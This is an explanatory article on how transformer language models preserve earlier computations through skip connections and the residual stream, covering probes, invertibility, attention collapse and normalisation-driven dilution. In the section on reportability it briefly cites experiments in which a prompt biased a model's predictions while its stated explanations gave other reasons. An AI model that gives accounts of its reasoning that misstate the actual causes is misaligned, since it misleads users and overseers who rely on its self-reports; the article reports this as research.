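# How transformers keep the results of earlier computations: skip connections, the residual stream and superposition

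## How a transformer carries information, and what it means to preserve it

A transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models in wide use are decoder-only transformers, in which the processing at each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The network is a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer does a small part of the computation. Late layers often depend on results from early ones. Skip connections make these results available by carrying each layer's input past the layer unchanged, so that the layer's output is added to its input instead of replacing it. The running sum is a vector called the residual stream. Whether an early result is "still there" fifty layers later depends mostly on which of several things the phrase means.

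### One sentence, from tokens to prediction

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the text "Michael Jordan plays" to explain how a model arrives at "basketball". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The three vectors are the starting values of three residual streams, one for each position. At this point the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the player or the country.

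Each layer then does two things, attention first. An attention head copies information from the streams of earlier positions into the current one. To do so it multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at the current position and the key at an earlier one determines how much weight that earlier position gets, and the weights add up to one. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of position $j$ for the current position $i$, the head computes

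$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

and adds $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. So the weights $A$ settle where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what gets copied and in what form. In the example, a head at "Jordan" puts most of its weight on "Michael" and copies the first name over.

The MLP comes second. It works on each position separately, with no access to the others. One matrix turns the stream into the inputs of a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron applies a simple non-linear function, roughly "pass the input on if it is positive, otherwise give zero", and a second matrix turns the results back into a vector of the stream's size, which the layer adds. In Beckmann and Butlin's sketch the MLPs at "Jordan" combine the two names into a representation of the player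 and add facts about him that sit in the weights, such as that he plays basketball. A head in a later layer copies this to the position of "plays". After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the final stream at "plays" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and "basketball" comes out high. (In a real model many heads and MLPs share each of these steps. There is also a rescaling of the stream, called normalisation, before each layer reads it.)

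### Two routes

The fact about basketball first moved up the residual stream at "Jordan", from the layer that wrote it to the layer that read it. It then moved forward from "Jordan" to "plays" through the K/V cache, which stores the keys and values of all earlier positions. Upward and forward steps can alternate in any order, so a great many paths connect two distant points in the network.

However, higher layers cannot pass results directly back to lower ones. A head in layer 10 reads keys and values computed in layer 10 at the earlier positions, so it cannot use a result that first appears in layer 30. That result can reach the lower layers only through the text, when the model emits a token and that token comes in as a new embedding.

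Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from earlier positions into the 101st token of a text in Llama 3 70B (8 key-value heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Each link carries a vector of 128 numbers. They cite this against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one prediction step with the next.

Birch's view is stronger than it looks when judged by the number alone. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, also treats the cache as a persistent state, but grants that a provider can throw it away and recompute it from the text without changing the next token. So in ordinary use, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. Keeping the cache saves the model from having to identify the player again at "plays". Since the model has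 a fixed number of layers at each position, reusing earlier work can let it reach an answer when it would otherwise run out of layers. A transformer could lose these intermediate results on the way, even though the words stay in the transcript.

### Where the idea comes from

Skip connections are older than transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, trace them to LSTMs and highway networks, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and to the residual networks that followed. Others often called the running vector "the embedding", but they preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed that the vector at one position often stores information about other tokens, which "embedding" obscures. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass results to one another by writing to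 it and reading from it, and what a layer adds stays there until another layer deletes it.

That last claim follows from the addition, but the same paper contains a reason to doubt how far it applies. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the 25 layers below have about 100 times as many, and all of them have to share the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected space to be scarce, and reported hints that some neurons and heads clear space. The models they analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs, so in 2021 the picture of a large model was mostly extrapolation.

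The best-known statement of the more optimistic reading is an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. *Latent Introspection* (2026), the full paper by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, cites it as "How information flows through transformers", while Beckmann and Butlin cite it as "KV streams". Both references lead to the same post on X, which the timestamp in its identifier dates to 11 September 2025 (UTC). Janus argues that earlier states reach any point in the network by a huge number of routes, and that the transformations along them are "probably not very destructive" because of the skip connections and the high dimension. Janus concludes that the architecture permits a model to look back on its own earlier processing, but treats what real models do with this opportunity as a separate question.

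This argument is based on the transformer's architecture, and no measurement supports the "probably". It could be right, but it is hard to test as stated because a transformation that is harmless by one standard can be ruinous by another.

### Features, directions and probes

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* illustrates a stored result with a model that works out (3 + 4) * 2 in one pass through its layers. The model needs a seven along the way, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. Whatever one layer passes to the next at the same position has to go through the residual stream, so the seven should be there. Researchers call such an item a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream, and that the further the vector extends in that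 direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has only two dimensions. Let the feature "about sport" have the direction s = (0.6, 0.8) and the feature "is a surname" the direction n = (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular and have length one. One layer adds 3s = (1.8, 2.4) to the stream, and another adds n = (−0.8, 0.6). The stream then holds the sum, (1.0, 3.0), and you can't tell much about either feature from just one of these two numbers.

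A layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For sport this gives 1.0 × 0.6 + 3.0 × 0.8 = 3.0, and for surname 1.0 × (−0.8) + 3.0 × 0.6 = 1.0. Both readings match the stored amounts exactly because the directions are perpendicular. If they were only nearly perpendicular, each reading would include a little of the other feature, as happens when the stream holds more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

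A researcher studying a real model does not know s in advance, but can fit a linear probe. She collects many states, labels each by whether its text was about sport, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $c$ so that $w \cdot x + c$ is positive for the sport texts and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new texts, the property is linearly readable at that layer.

Another readout, the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state. As *J-Space* explains, this shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* uses the example of a question about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. A model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer "eight", and the lens shows the leading prediction at each layer.

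### Four senses of "preserved"

In the weakest sense, an early result is preserved if it is *recoverable*, meaning that different results leave different states, so some function, however complicated, could compute the result from the state. A result can be recoverable even when no linear probe can find it. Suppose the state is (a, b), where a and b are two facts that are each either 0 or 1, and that an early layer computed whether exactly one of them holds but a later layer cancelled this result. The result is still recoverable because it can be computed again from a and b. But a linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $c$ would need $w_1 + c$ and $w_2 + c$ to be positive, for the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $c$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c$ to be negative, for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the first pair shows that $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$ must be positive, while adding the second pair shows that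 it must be negative, so no such probe exists.

Recoverability also doesn't depend on how much two states differ. States that differ only in the tenth decimal place count as distinct, although the low-precision arithmetic of a deployed model would round the difference away.

A result is *readable* if a simple linear readout does recover it. This is a much stronger condition, but it doesn't show that the model uses the result. If all later layers read only along n, a probe for sport still works perfectly on the earlier state (1.0, 3.0). Removing the sport component leaves (−0.8, 0.6), but the reading along n is still 1.0, so (normalisation aside) everything the later layers compute stays the same.

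To show that a network *uses* a result, researchers have to intervene. They remove a component, replace it with the one from a different input, or add one, and see whether the later computation changes. In a recorded talk, David Bau (2026) says that information about the input is almost always present in a network, and that people used to think the network probably used all of it. Interventions showed that networks use a very small part of it.

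A model can also use information that a linear probe misses, so these senses don't quite form a strict order. For example, a linear probe can't read "exactly one of a and b" from the values of a and b, but two neurons can compute it: max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1) gives 0 when neither holds, 1 when one does, and 0 when both do. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that information was lost than it may seem.

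Finally, a result is *reportable* if the model's statements about its states can convey it. A result can influence the model's output without appearing in those statements. *Latent Introspection* cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which something in the prompt biased a model's predictions, but the model's explanations gave other reasons.

The paper's own experiment bears more directly on earlier states. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as death or programming, to its middle layers while it processed a first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the exchange. They had fixed the exchange's wording beforehand, so the text was the same with and without the injection, and only the cached keys and values could carry the concept forward. When they accurately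 described the procedure to the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they gave it a shuffled list of the nine concepts to choose from, the logit lens near layer 62 of 64 recovered up to 1.66 bits about which concept had been injected, out of a possible 3.17. The signal dropped in the last layers, before the output.

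So the concept had carried over into a later turn and changed what late layers computed, but the answer to the direct question was still no. The prompt makes a large difference. When the question followed a document explaining the K/V cache, based partly on janus's essay, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) object that a readout like this one shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and vgel, Vaněk and colleagues accept this limit. In Lederman and Mahowald's own experiments, large open models that answered "yes" could detect that something had happened without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words like "apple".

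## How skip connections carry a vector through many layers

Before a model can use or report an early result, that result has to reach the later layers. Let $x_0$ be the embedding at one position, and let $F_l(x_{l-1})$ be the vector that step $l$ adds to the stream. Attention and the MLP count as separate steps here, so a 32-layer model takes 64 of them. (An attention step also depends on the streams at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) Each step computes

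$$x_l = x_{l-1} + F_l(x_{l-1})$$

Substituting the first step into the second gives $x_2 = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1)$. Continuing to the last step $L$ gives the unrolled equation:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_l(x_{l-1})$$

So the final stream is the embedding plus everything that any step added. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this for image-recognition networks and pointed out that the state at any depth is the state at any earlier depth plus whatever the steps in between added. In a transformer, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) notes, the state at any point therefore splits into the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps before it. The unembedding multiplies the final stream by a matrix, so the scores for the next token split in the same way (apart from the final normalisation), and a researcher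 can work out how much each step added to the score of "basketball".

In a network without skip connections, each layer replaces the state instead of adding to it, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also draws. If we ignore the non-linear parts, the final state is $W_L \cdots W_2 W_1 x_0$, so an early result remains only if every later matrix passes it on.

Suppose a network without skip connections starts with 3.0 units along the "about sport" direction s, and each of its 64 layers multiplies that component by 0.9. At the end, $3.0 \times 0.9^{64} \approx 0.0035$ units remain, or about 0.1% of the original. If the network has skip connections and no layer writes anything along s, the component is still 3.0 at the end. Without skip connections, the network could keep it at 3.0 only by learning 64 matrices that each copy it exactly.

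However, the component along s can still decay with a skip connection. If each step adds −0.1 times the current component, the component is again multiplied by 0.9 per step and ends at 0.0035. With a skip connection, the component stays the same by default and changes only when a step writes along s.

### Virtual weights

Since the steps in between don't touch what they leave alone, a researcher can measure the direct connection between two distant layers by multiplying just two matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. Take a stream with three dimensions. Layer 5 produces two numbers, p and q, and writes them to the stream with the matrix $W_{out}$. Layer 50 reads from the stream with the matrix $W_{in}$:

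$$W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{in} W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Layer 5 adds (p, q, 0) to the stream. The first neuron of layer 50 receives 2p from this vector, and the second receives nothing because it reads only the third dimension. The number q stays in the stream, where a probe would find it, but layer 50 doesn't read it directly.

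The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space with a matrix $R$, replacing $W_{out}$ with $R W_{out}$ and $W_{in}$ with $W_{in} R^T$ throughout the model, the model would behave as before. The virtual weights would not change because $R^T R$ is the identity.

This calculation ignores normalisation, which multiplies what layer 50 reads by a factor that varies with the input. It also covers only the direct connection. Layer 20 might read q and write something that layer 50 does read, so a zero in the product doesn't show that q has no influence on layer 50.

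### Gradients and paths

The same addition helps in training, which adjusts each layer according to the gradient, meaning how much the model's error would change if the state at that layer changed slightly. Let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of step $l$, the matrix that gives the change in the step's output for a small change in its input. With a skip connection, a small change at the input of the step arrives at its output once unchanged and once through $J_l$, so over the whole network

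$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_0} = (I + J_L) \cdots (I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity, the matrix that leaves a vector as it is. Without skip connections the product would be $J_L \cdots J_2 J_1$. Multiplying out the two-step case gives

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

Each term is a path. The change can bypass both steps, or it can go through only the first, only the second, or both. With 64 steps there are $2^{64}$ paths, about 18 billion billion. He and colleagues separate the direct path from the rest and argue that the gradient is unlikely to vanish, because the other terms would have to cancel the direct path's term exactly for every example in a batch.

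The number of paths is a poor measure of how much gets through, because the contributions along them can add up or cancel. If every $J_l$ multiplies by 0.1, the whole product is $1.1^{64}$, about 446, of which the direct path supplies 1. If every $J_l$ multiplies by −0.1, there are just as many paths and the direct path still supplies 1, but the other paths cancel almost all of it, leaving a product of $0.9^{64}$, about 0.001. This weakens janus's appeal to the huge number of routes between two points in a transformer.

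The Jacobian expansion describes small changes, but Elhage and colleagues expand the values themselves. They write a model with one attention layer and no MLP as a sum of one direct term and one term for each head. The direct term goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding, so it can depend only on the current token. It captures common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The model can use earlier tokens only through the heads. The sum is exact only if we treat the attention weights as given, although they too depend on the stream. An MLP's output doesn't split this way because its neurons are non-linear.

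### What happened when researchers changed the skip path

Experiments on training deep image classifiers made skip connections standard. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) showed that without skip connections, a deeper network could have a higher error than a shallower one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 18-layer network had a validation error of 27.94% and a plain 34-layer network had 28.54%. The deeper network also had the higher training error, so overfitting can't explain the gap. It should have been able to reach at least as low a training error as the shallower one, because adding layers that copy their input to a trained network leaves its predictions unchanged. With skip connections, and no additional parameters, the validation errors were 27.88% for 18 layers and 25.03% for 34.

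The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A plain 110-layer network had an error rate above 60%, while one with skip connections got down to 6.43%.

Vanishing gradients, the usual explanation for such failures, seemed unlikely to He and colleagues in this case. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which kept the forward signals from dying out, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes too. Training three times as long did not solve the problem. They suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

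A few months later, the same group tested skip paths that carried something other than an exact copy. They changed all 54 skip connections in a 110-layer network in the same way and reported the median test error on CIFAR-10 over five runs. They counted an error above 20% as a failure.

| What multiplies the skip path | What multiplies the layer's output | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 1 | 6.61% |
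| 0 (no skip connection) | 1 | failed |
| 0.5 | 1 | failed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.35% |
| learned gate | one minus the gate | 8.70% at best |
| learned gate, starting near 0.5 | 1 | 12.86% |
| learned gate, starting near 1 | 1 | 6.91% |
| learned matrix | 1 | 12.22% |
| random zeros (half the entries) | 1 | failed |

Halving the vector on the skip path 54 times multiplies it by about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. The gate that worked best started at about 0.9975, which leaves roughly 87% of the vector after 54 steps. Training could have made the gates and the learned matrix copy their input exactly, so these networks could represent everything the original could. They still ended with higher training errors, and He and colleagues concluded that the cause was difficulty in optimisation.

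These networks still applied a non-linear function after each addition, so the unrolled equation held only approximately. Moving all such operations off the skip path and into the branch lowered the error from 6.61% to 6.37%, while normalising after the addition raised it to 8.17%. Transformers come in two corresponding designs. As *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) sets them out, a "pre-norm" step computes $x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x))$ and a "post-norm" step computes $\mathrm{norm}(x + F(x))$. Only the pre-norm design leaves the skip path clean, and the unrolled equation holds exactly only for it. (Designers have since modified the skip path in other ways, partly because the stream tends to grow with depth.)

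The ResNet experiments are strong evidence that an unaltered skip path makes deep networks easier to train. They did not measure whether later layers preserve any given early result, so they are much weaker evidence on that question.

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that in a transformer made only of attention, without skip connections or MLPs, the states at different positions become more and more alike. Suppose two positions have the values 0 and 1, and each puts a weight of 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. Their new values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the difference has dropped from 1 to 0.4. After ten such layers it is about 0.0001. In a real network the weights also change, because as the states become more similar, so do the attention scores. This makes the weights more even, so each layer removes a larger share of the remaining difference. The proof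 gives a doubly exponential rate, which means that the number of zeros after the decimal point grows exponentially with depth.

In the limit, the matrix with one row per position has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of a single vector. Once every position holds nearly the same vector, whatever the model had computed about "Jordan" in particular is practically lost.

Dong and colleagues also found that skip connections and MLPs stop the collapse. *Miti-DETR* (2021), an object-detection paper that builds on their result, adds that skip connections are crucial, while MLPs mainly slow the collapse, and more powerful MLPs slow it more. In the example, a skip connection gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the difference grows to 1.4. But the average has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, so the difference has shrunk by 30% relative to the average. A skip connection alone therefore doesn't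 guarantee that the collapse will stop, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) cites work by Noci and colleagues in which badly scaled weights lead to the same collapse.

### When adding loses information

According to Elhage and colleagues, information in a subspace persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". In one sense this is trivially true, because every term in the unrolled equation stays in the sum. But if a later layer adds the exact negative of one of those terms, the two cancel and nobody can recover either from the total.

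An MLP can erase the whole stream this way by computing the update $F(x) = -x$, which gives $x + F(x) = 0$ for every input. Two neurons per dimension are enough, since $-x = \max(0, -x) - \max(0, x)$, and a typical MLP has four. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of transformers with hand-set weights, generalises the trick. For any function that an MLP could compute by itself, it shows how to build an MLP whose output plus its input equals that function, so the layer behaves as if it had no skip connection. The book's basic layer has no normalisation. With pre-norm, an MLP can't cancel every possible stream, because normalisation removes the stream's length, which determines how much to subtract. It can still cancel a vector whose length is predictable.

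The word "actively" also makes the claim incomplete, because a write can be lost without any layer reading it and subtracting it. Suppose an early layer writes 3.0 along s, and an attention head later writes −2.0 along s because of something at an earlier position. The head doesn't read the 3.0 and would have written the same −2.0 without it. The stream now holds 1.0 along s, which could also have come from writes of 4.0 and −3.0, or from a single write of 1.0. If the head's contribution can't be worked out from the rest of the stream at this position, the original 3.0 can't be either.

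A researcher can store each layer's output during the run, but a later layer receives only the sum of the token embedding and all earlier outputs. It can distinguish two outputs only if they lie in separate directions. Elhage and colleagues think this is often possible, because a head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap, and the token embeddings mostly take up a small fraction of the dimensions. However, a stream of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, so their claim is most likely to hold when few of those dimensions are in use.

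### When a layer is invertible

A whole layer $x + F(x)$ avoids such losses if the Lipschitz constant of $F$ is below one. This constant is the smallest number $K$ for which the outputs of $F$ are never more than $K$ times as far apart as its inputs. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) show in *Invertible Residual Networks* that the layer is then invertible. The core of the argument is that different states stay different. If two states are a distance $D$ apart, their updates differ by at most $KD$, so the new states are still at least $(1 - K)D$ apart.

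One can also compute the input from the output $y$ by starting with the guess $y$ and repeatedly replacing the current guess $x$ with $y - F(x)$. For $F(x) = -0.5x$ and $y = 1$, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. This is the correct input because $2 + F(2) = 2 - 1 = 1$. The update $F(x) = -x$, which erases everything, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly one, so it narrowly fails the condition that the constant be less than one.

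Even when the condition holds, inverting a layer can magnify small errors by up to $1/(1-K)$, which is 10 for $K = 0.9$. Over 54 layers, the worst case is a factor of $10^{54}$, which is too large for any realistic numerical precision. In practice, the errors can be much smaller. Behrmann and colleagues recovered the inputs to their constrained image networks with imperceptible errors after 5 to 20 rounds of guessing per layer. Holding $K$ to about 0.9 raised the classification error on CIFAR-10 only from 6.69% to 6.78%, while holding it to 0.5 raised the error to 8.71%.

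Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, so the same team also tested networks trained without it. A standard residual network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was still invertible, but reconstruction failed for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That failure doesn't prove that those networks have no inverse, because the guesses can diverge even when one exists. For $F(x) = 2x$ and $y = 3$, they run 3, −3, 9, although the answer is 1. But an analysis of the CIFAR-10 network's layers also suggested that it wasn't invertible. The team concluded that invertibility without the constraint is unlikely but possible, and hard to predict.

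Attention in trained transformers does not, in general, meet the condition. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, if three positions have one-dimensional states 0, 10 and −10, and every weight matrix equals one, the position with the value 0 attends equally to all three and outputs their average, 0. Raising its value slightly shifts its attention strongly towards 10. Its output changes about 67 times as fast as its input, and this ratio grows without limit as the other two values move further apart.

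Kim and colleagues then tried to undo an attention step with its skip connection by repeated guessing, using random weights and inputs of this difficult kind. The reconstruction failed for ordinary attention but worked for a modified form that they had designed to have a finite constant, provided they scaled its output down enough. This shows that reconstruction can fail for ordinary attention, but they had picked the inputs to make it fail.

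Normalisation helps in a pre-norm transformer because it bounds the input to each step. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* treats both the normalised MLP and the normalised attention step as having finite constants, but these can still be above one. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), the bound for an MLP is proportional to the product of the sizes of its two weight matrices, and the bound for attention grows with the sizes of the queries, keys and values unless they have unit length. Nothing in ordinary training keeps these bounds small. But dividing by the length of a large stream makes a step less sensitive to changes in it, so it should be easier for the constants to stay below one in later layers if the stream has grown by then.

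A layer can lose information even if it changes the stream only a little. *UniAttn* (2025) reports that in pretrained language models a layer's input and output have a high cosine similarity, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. This measures the size of the update, whereas invertibility depends on how the update changes with the input. For example, if a layer completely erases one of 4,096 equally strong components, the cosine similarity is still 0.9999.

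The condition appears to limit transformers more than it did image networks. On a small character-level language task, Kim and colleagues needed 16 layers of their invertible attention to do about as well as 4 layers of standard attention (a test loss of 1.029 against 1.032). This could mean that useful layers have to change the stream in ways the condition forbids, although their method divided by a conservative upper bound, which probably restricted each layer more than necessary.

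From this evidence, I think trained transformers very likely break the condition in some layers, but breaking it doesn't prove that anything was lost.

 

A layer can break the condition and still keep apart all the states that actually occur. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost all parameter settings, different prompts lead to different final states at the last position. This result covers only the finite number of prompts that fit into the context window, so it is much weaker than invertibility on every possible vector. It could hold even if a layer erased one direction completely, as long as no two prompts had states that differed only in that direction. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in the models it covers, but it finds that the smallest distances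 between states can shrink substantially with longer contexts and when the numbers are stored at very low precision.

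## How early contributions are diluted, and the designs meant to prevent it

An early layer's contribution stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, but the stream's magnitude keeps growing. Later layers read a normalised copy of the stream, in which the early contribution shrinks as the stream grows. Researchers call this dilution. A contribution can be intact in the stream and still be too small in the normalised copy for a later layer to respond to it.

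### What a later layer sees after normalisation

RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common forms of normalisation, rescales the stream to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of the stream. (LayerNorm first subtracts the average entry, and both forms usually multiply each entry by a learned gain afterwards.) If the stream holds $a$ units along a direction s, a layer that reads along s gets $\sqrt{d}\,a / \lVert x \rVert$, which depends on the rest of the stream as well as on $a$.

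The two-dimensional stream (1.0, 3.0) from the first section holds 1.0 unit of "is a surname" and 3.0 units of "about sport". Its length is about 3.16, so a layer reads sport as $\sqrt{2} \times 3.0 / 3.16 \approx 1.34$. If later layers add another 9.0 units along the surname direction, the stream still holds 3.0 units of sport, but its length rises to 10.44 and the reading drops to 0.41. A neuron that computes max(0, reading − 0.5) would then output zero instead of 0.84.

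Post-norm rescales the stream itself, including everything early layers wrote to it, whereas pre-norm rescales only the copy that each layer reads. Suppose that the embedding has length one, that normalisation sets the length to one, and that each of 64 steps adds a vector of length one, perpendicular to everything before it. With post-norm, every step divides the old content by $\sqrt{2}$, so the embedding shrinks to $2^{-32}$ of its original size, or about two ten-billionths. With pre-norm, the stream grows to a length of $\sqrt{65} \approx 8.1$, and a late layer reads the embedding at about 12% of its original size.

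The gradient shrinks by the same factor on its way back along the skip path. *Mix-LN* (2024) reports measurements from the start of training that are consistent with this. In a post-norm model the gradients nearly vanished in the early layers, while in a pre-norm model they were healthy there but weak in the late layers. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026), developers of large language models moved to pre-norm because post-norm was unstable at scale, and accepted dilution as a tradeoff.

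### How fast the stream grows

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains why the stream should grow. Suppose that $L$ steps have each added an independent random vector of length one. The expected squared length of the sum is then $L$, so the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. To have a large effect on the stream, such as overwriting it, the next step needs an output of about the same length. Training therefore favors larger outputs from later steps, which make the stream grow faster still.

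The best-known measurement of the stream's growth is by Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and found that the length of the residual stream vector grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41.

Suppose the stream at layer 5 has a length of 10 and holds 3.0 units along the sport direction, which is 30% of its length. By layer 41 the length has grown by a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$, to about 49. If no later layer writes along the sport direction, the 3.0 units are about 6% of the new length. If the length kept growing at the same rate, the share at the last layer would be 4.5%.

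Updates in a trained transformer can dilute earlier contributions less than updates in unrelated directions would. Heimersheim and Turner noticed that the updates in GPT-2-XL were too small to produce the observed growth of the residual stream if their directions were unrelated to the stream's. The updates must therefore point partly in the same direction as the stream, so some of the growth scales up what is already there, which by itself would not dilute anything. However, the measurement covers the stream as a whole and doesn't show which features the later layers reinforce.

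Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that training produces this growth because normalisation makes old features hard to delete. Normalisation hides the stream's length, and the amount to subtract depends on that length. It is easier to write new features slightly larger so that they outweigh the old ones. If this is right, dilution is partly a way of reducing the influence of features that the model no longer needs.

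They found support for one part of this account, that the growth is built into the weights. The matrices that attention heads use to copy information get larger with depth at roughly the same rate as the heads' outputs. When they fed normalised random vectors into the MLPs, the outputs also grew between layers 30 and 43 at the rate seen in real text. But the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real streams do, and the MLPs' weight matrices did not grow at the expected rate, so the mechanism remained partly unclear. They also didn't test whether the growth serves to drown out old features.

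In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the stream's length decreased at some depths. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that these models can predict that length well enough to cancel old content.

### A smaller share is not yet a loss

The sport component in the GPT-2-XL example has dropped from 30% to 6% of the stream's length, but a linear probe on the unnormalised stream would still return 3.0. A later layer can compensate for the dilution by using read weights 4.9 times as large. Since the growth in the stream's length is fairly consistent across texts, training could set the weights accordingly.

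Amplification can't separate the write from anything else that has accumulated along the same direction. Suppose each of the 36 layers in between adds a small random amount along s, typically 0.5 in either direction. Together these additions typically come to $0.5 \times \sqrt{36} = 3.0$, as much as the write itself. Multiplying the reading by 4.9 multiplies both, so the write is no easier to make out. But if the later writes are exactly perpendicular to s, larger weights could compensate even if the stream grew a hundredfold. Whether an early result stays readable therefore depends more on how much later layers add along its direction than on how much they add in total.

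Rounding can also erase small contributions. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the representable numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If one entry of the stream has grown to 100, adding 0.2 to it leaves it unchanged. A feature is usually spread over many entries, and the rounding errors partly average out, so this becomes serious only for very small contributions.

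In the first section's terms, dilution by itself leaves a result recoverable and usually readable. The main risk is that the result isn't used, because a layer doesn't respond to it when the layer's weights are too small for the current stream.

### Why late layers change so little

The growth also weakens the effect of late layers. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. So unless a late layer adds a much larger update than an early one, the layers after it receive almost the same normalised vector as it did.

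*Mix-LN* measured these angles in a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters and found that they shrank steadily with depth. In a comparable post-norm model, the late layers were more distinctive than the early ones. The paper concludes that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers, a problem now known as the "curse of depth". *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of different depths at the same width. The deeper models had a larger stream variance at the last layer, and their individual layers were less effective and more redundant.

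These results show that the growth and the poor use of depth occur together, but not that the growth is the cause. One way to test this is to reduce the growth and see whether the late layers become more useful. LayerNorm Scaling reduces it by multiplying the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that this brought no discernible improvement in depth use on three diagnostics. Models that started training shallow and gained layers along the way did use their late layers more, with or without LayerNorm Scaling. So the order in which the layers learn seems to matter at least as much as the length of the stream.

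The harm shows more directly in very deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing depth-dependent method, the loss of pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.) Post-norm models failed to train from 192 layers on, and models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. All methods used the same learning rate, and each was run only once at 512 layers.

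Post-norm can work at such depths if the skip path changes too. Chen and Wei trace post-norm's instability to the ordinary skip connection, along which the gradient vanishes as in the example above. They replaced that connection with one modelled on highway networks, which weight the skip path and the layer's output separately. Their KEEL models trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and outperformed pre-norm models at every depth tested, from 64 to 1,024 layers.

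### Several streams in parallel

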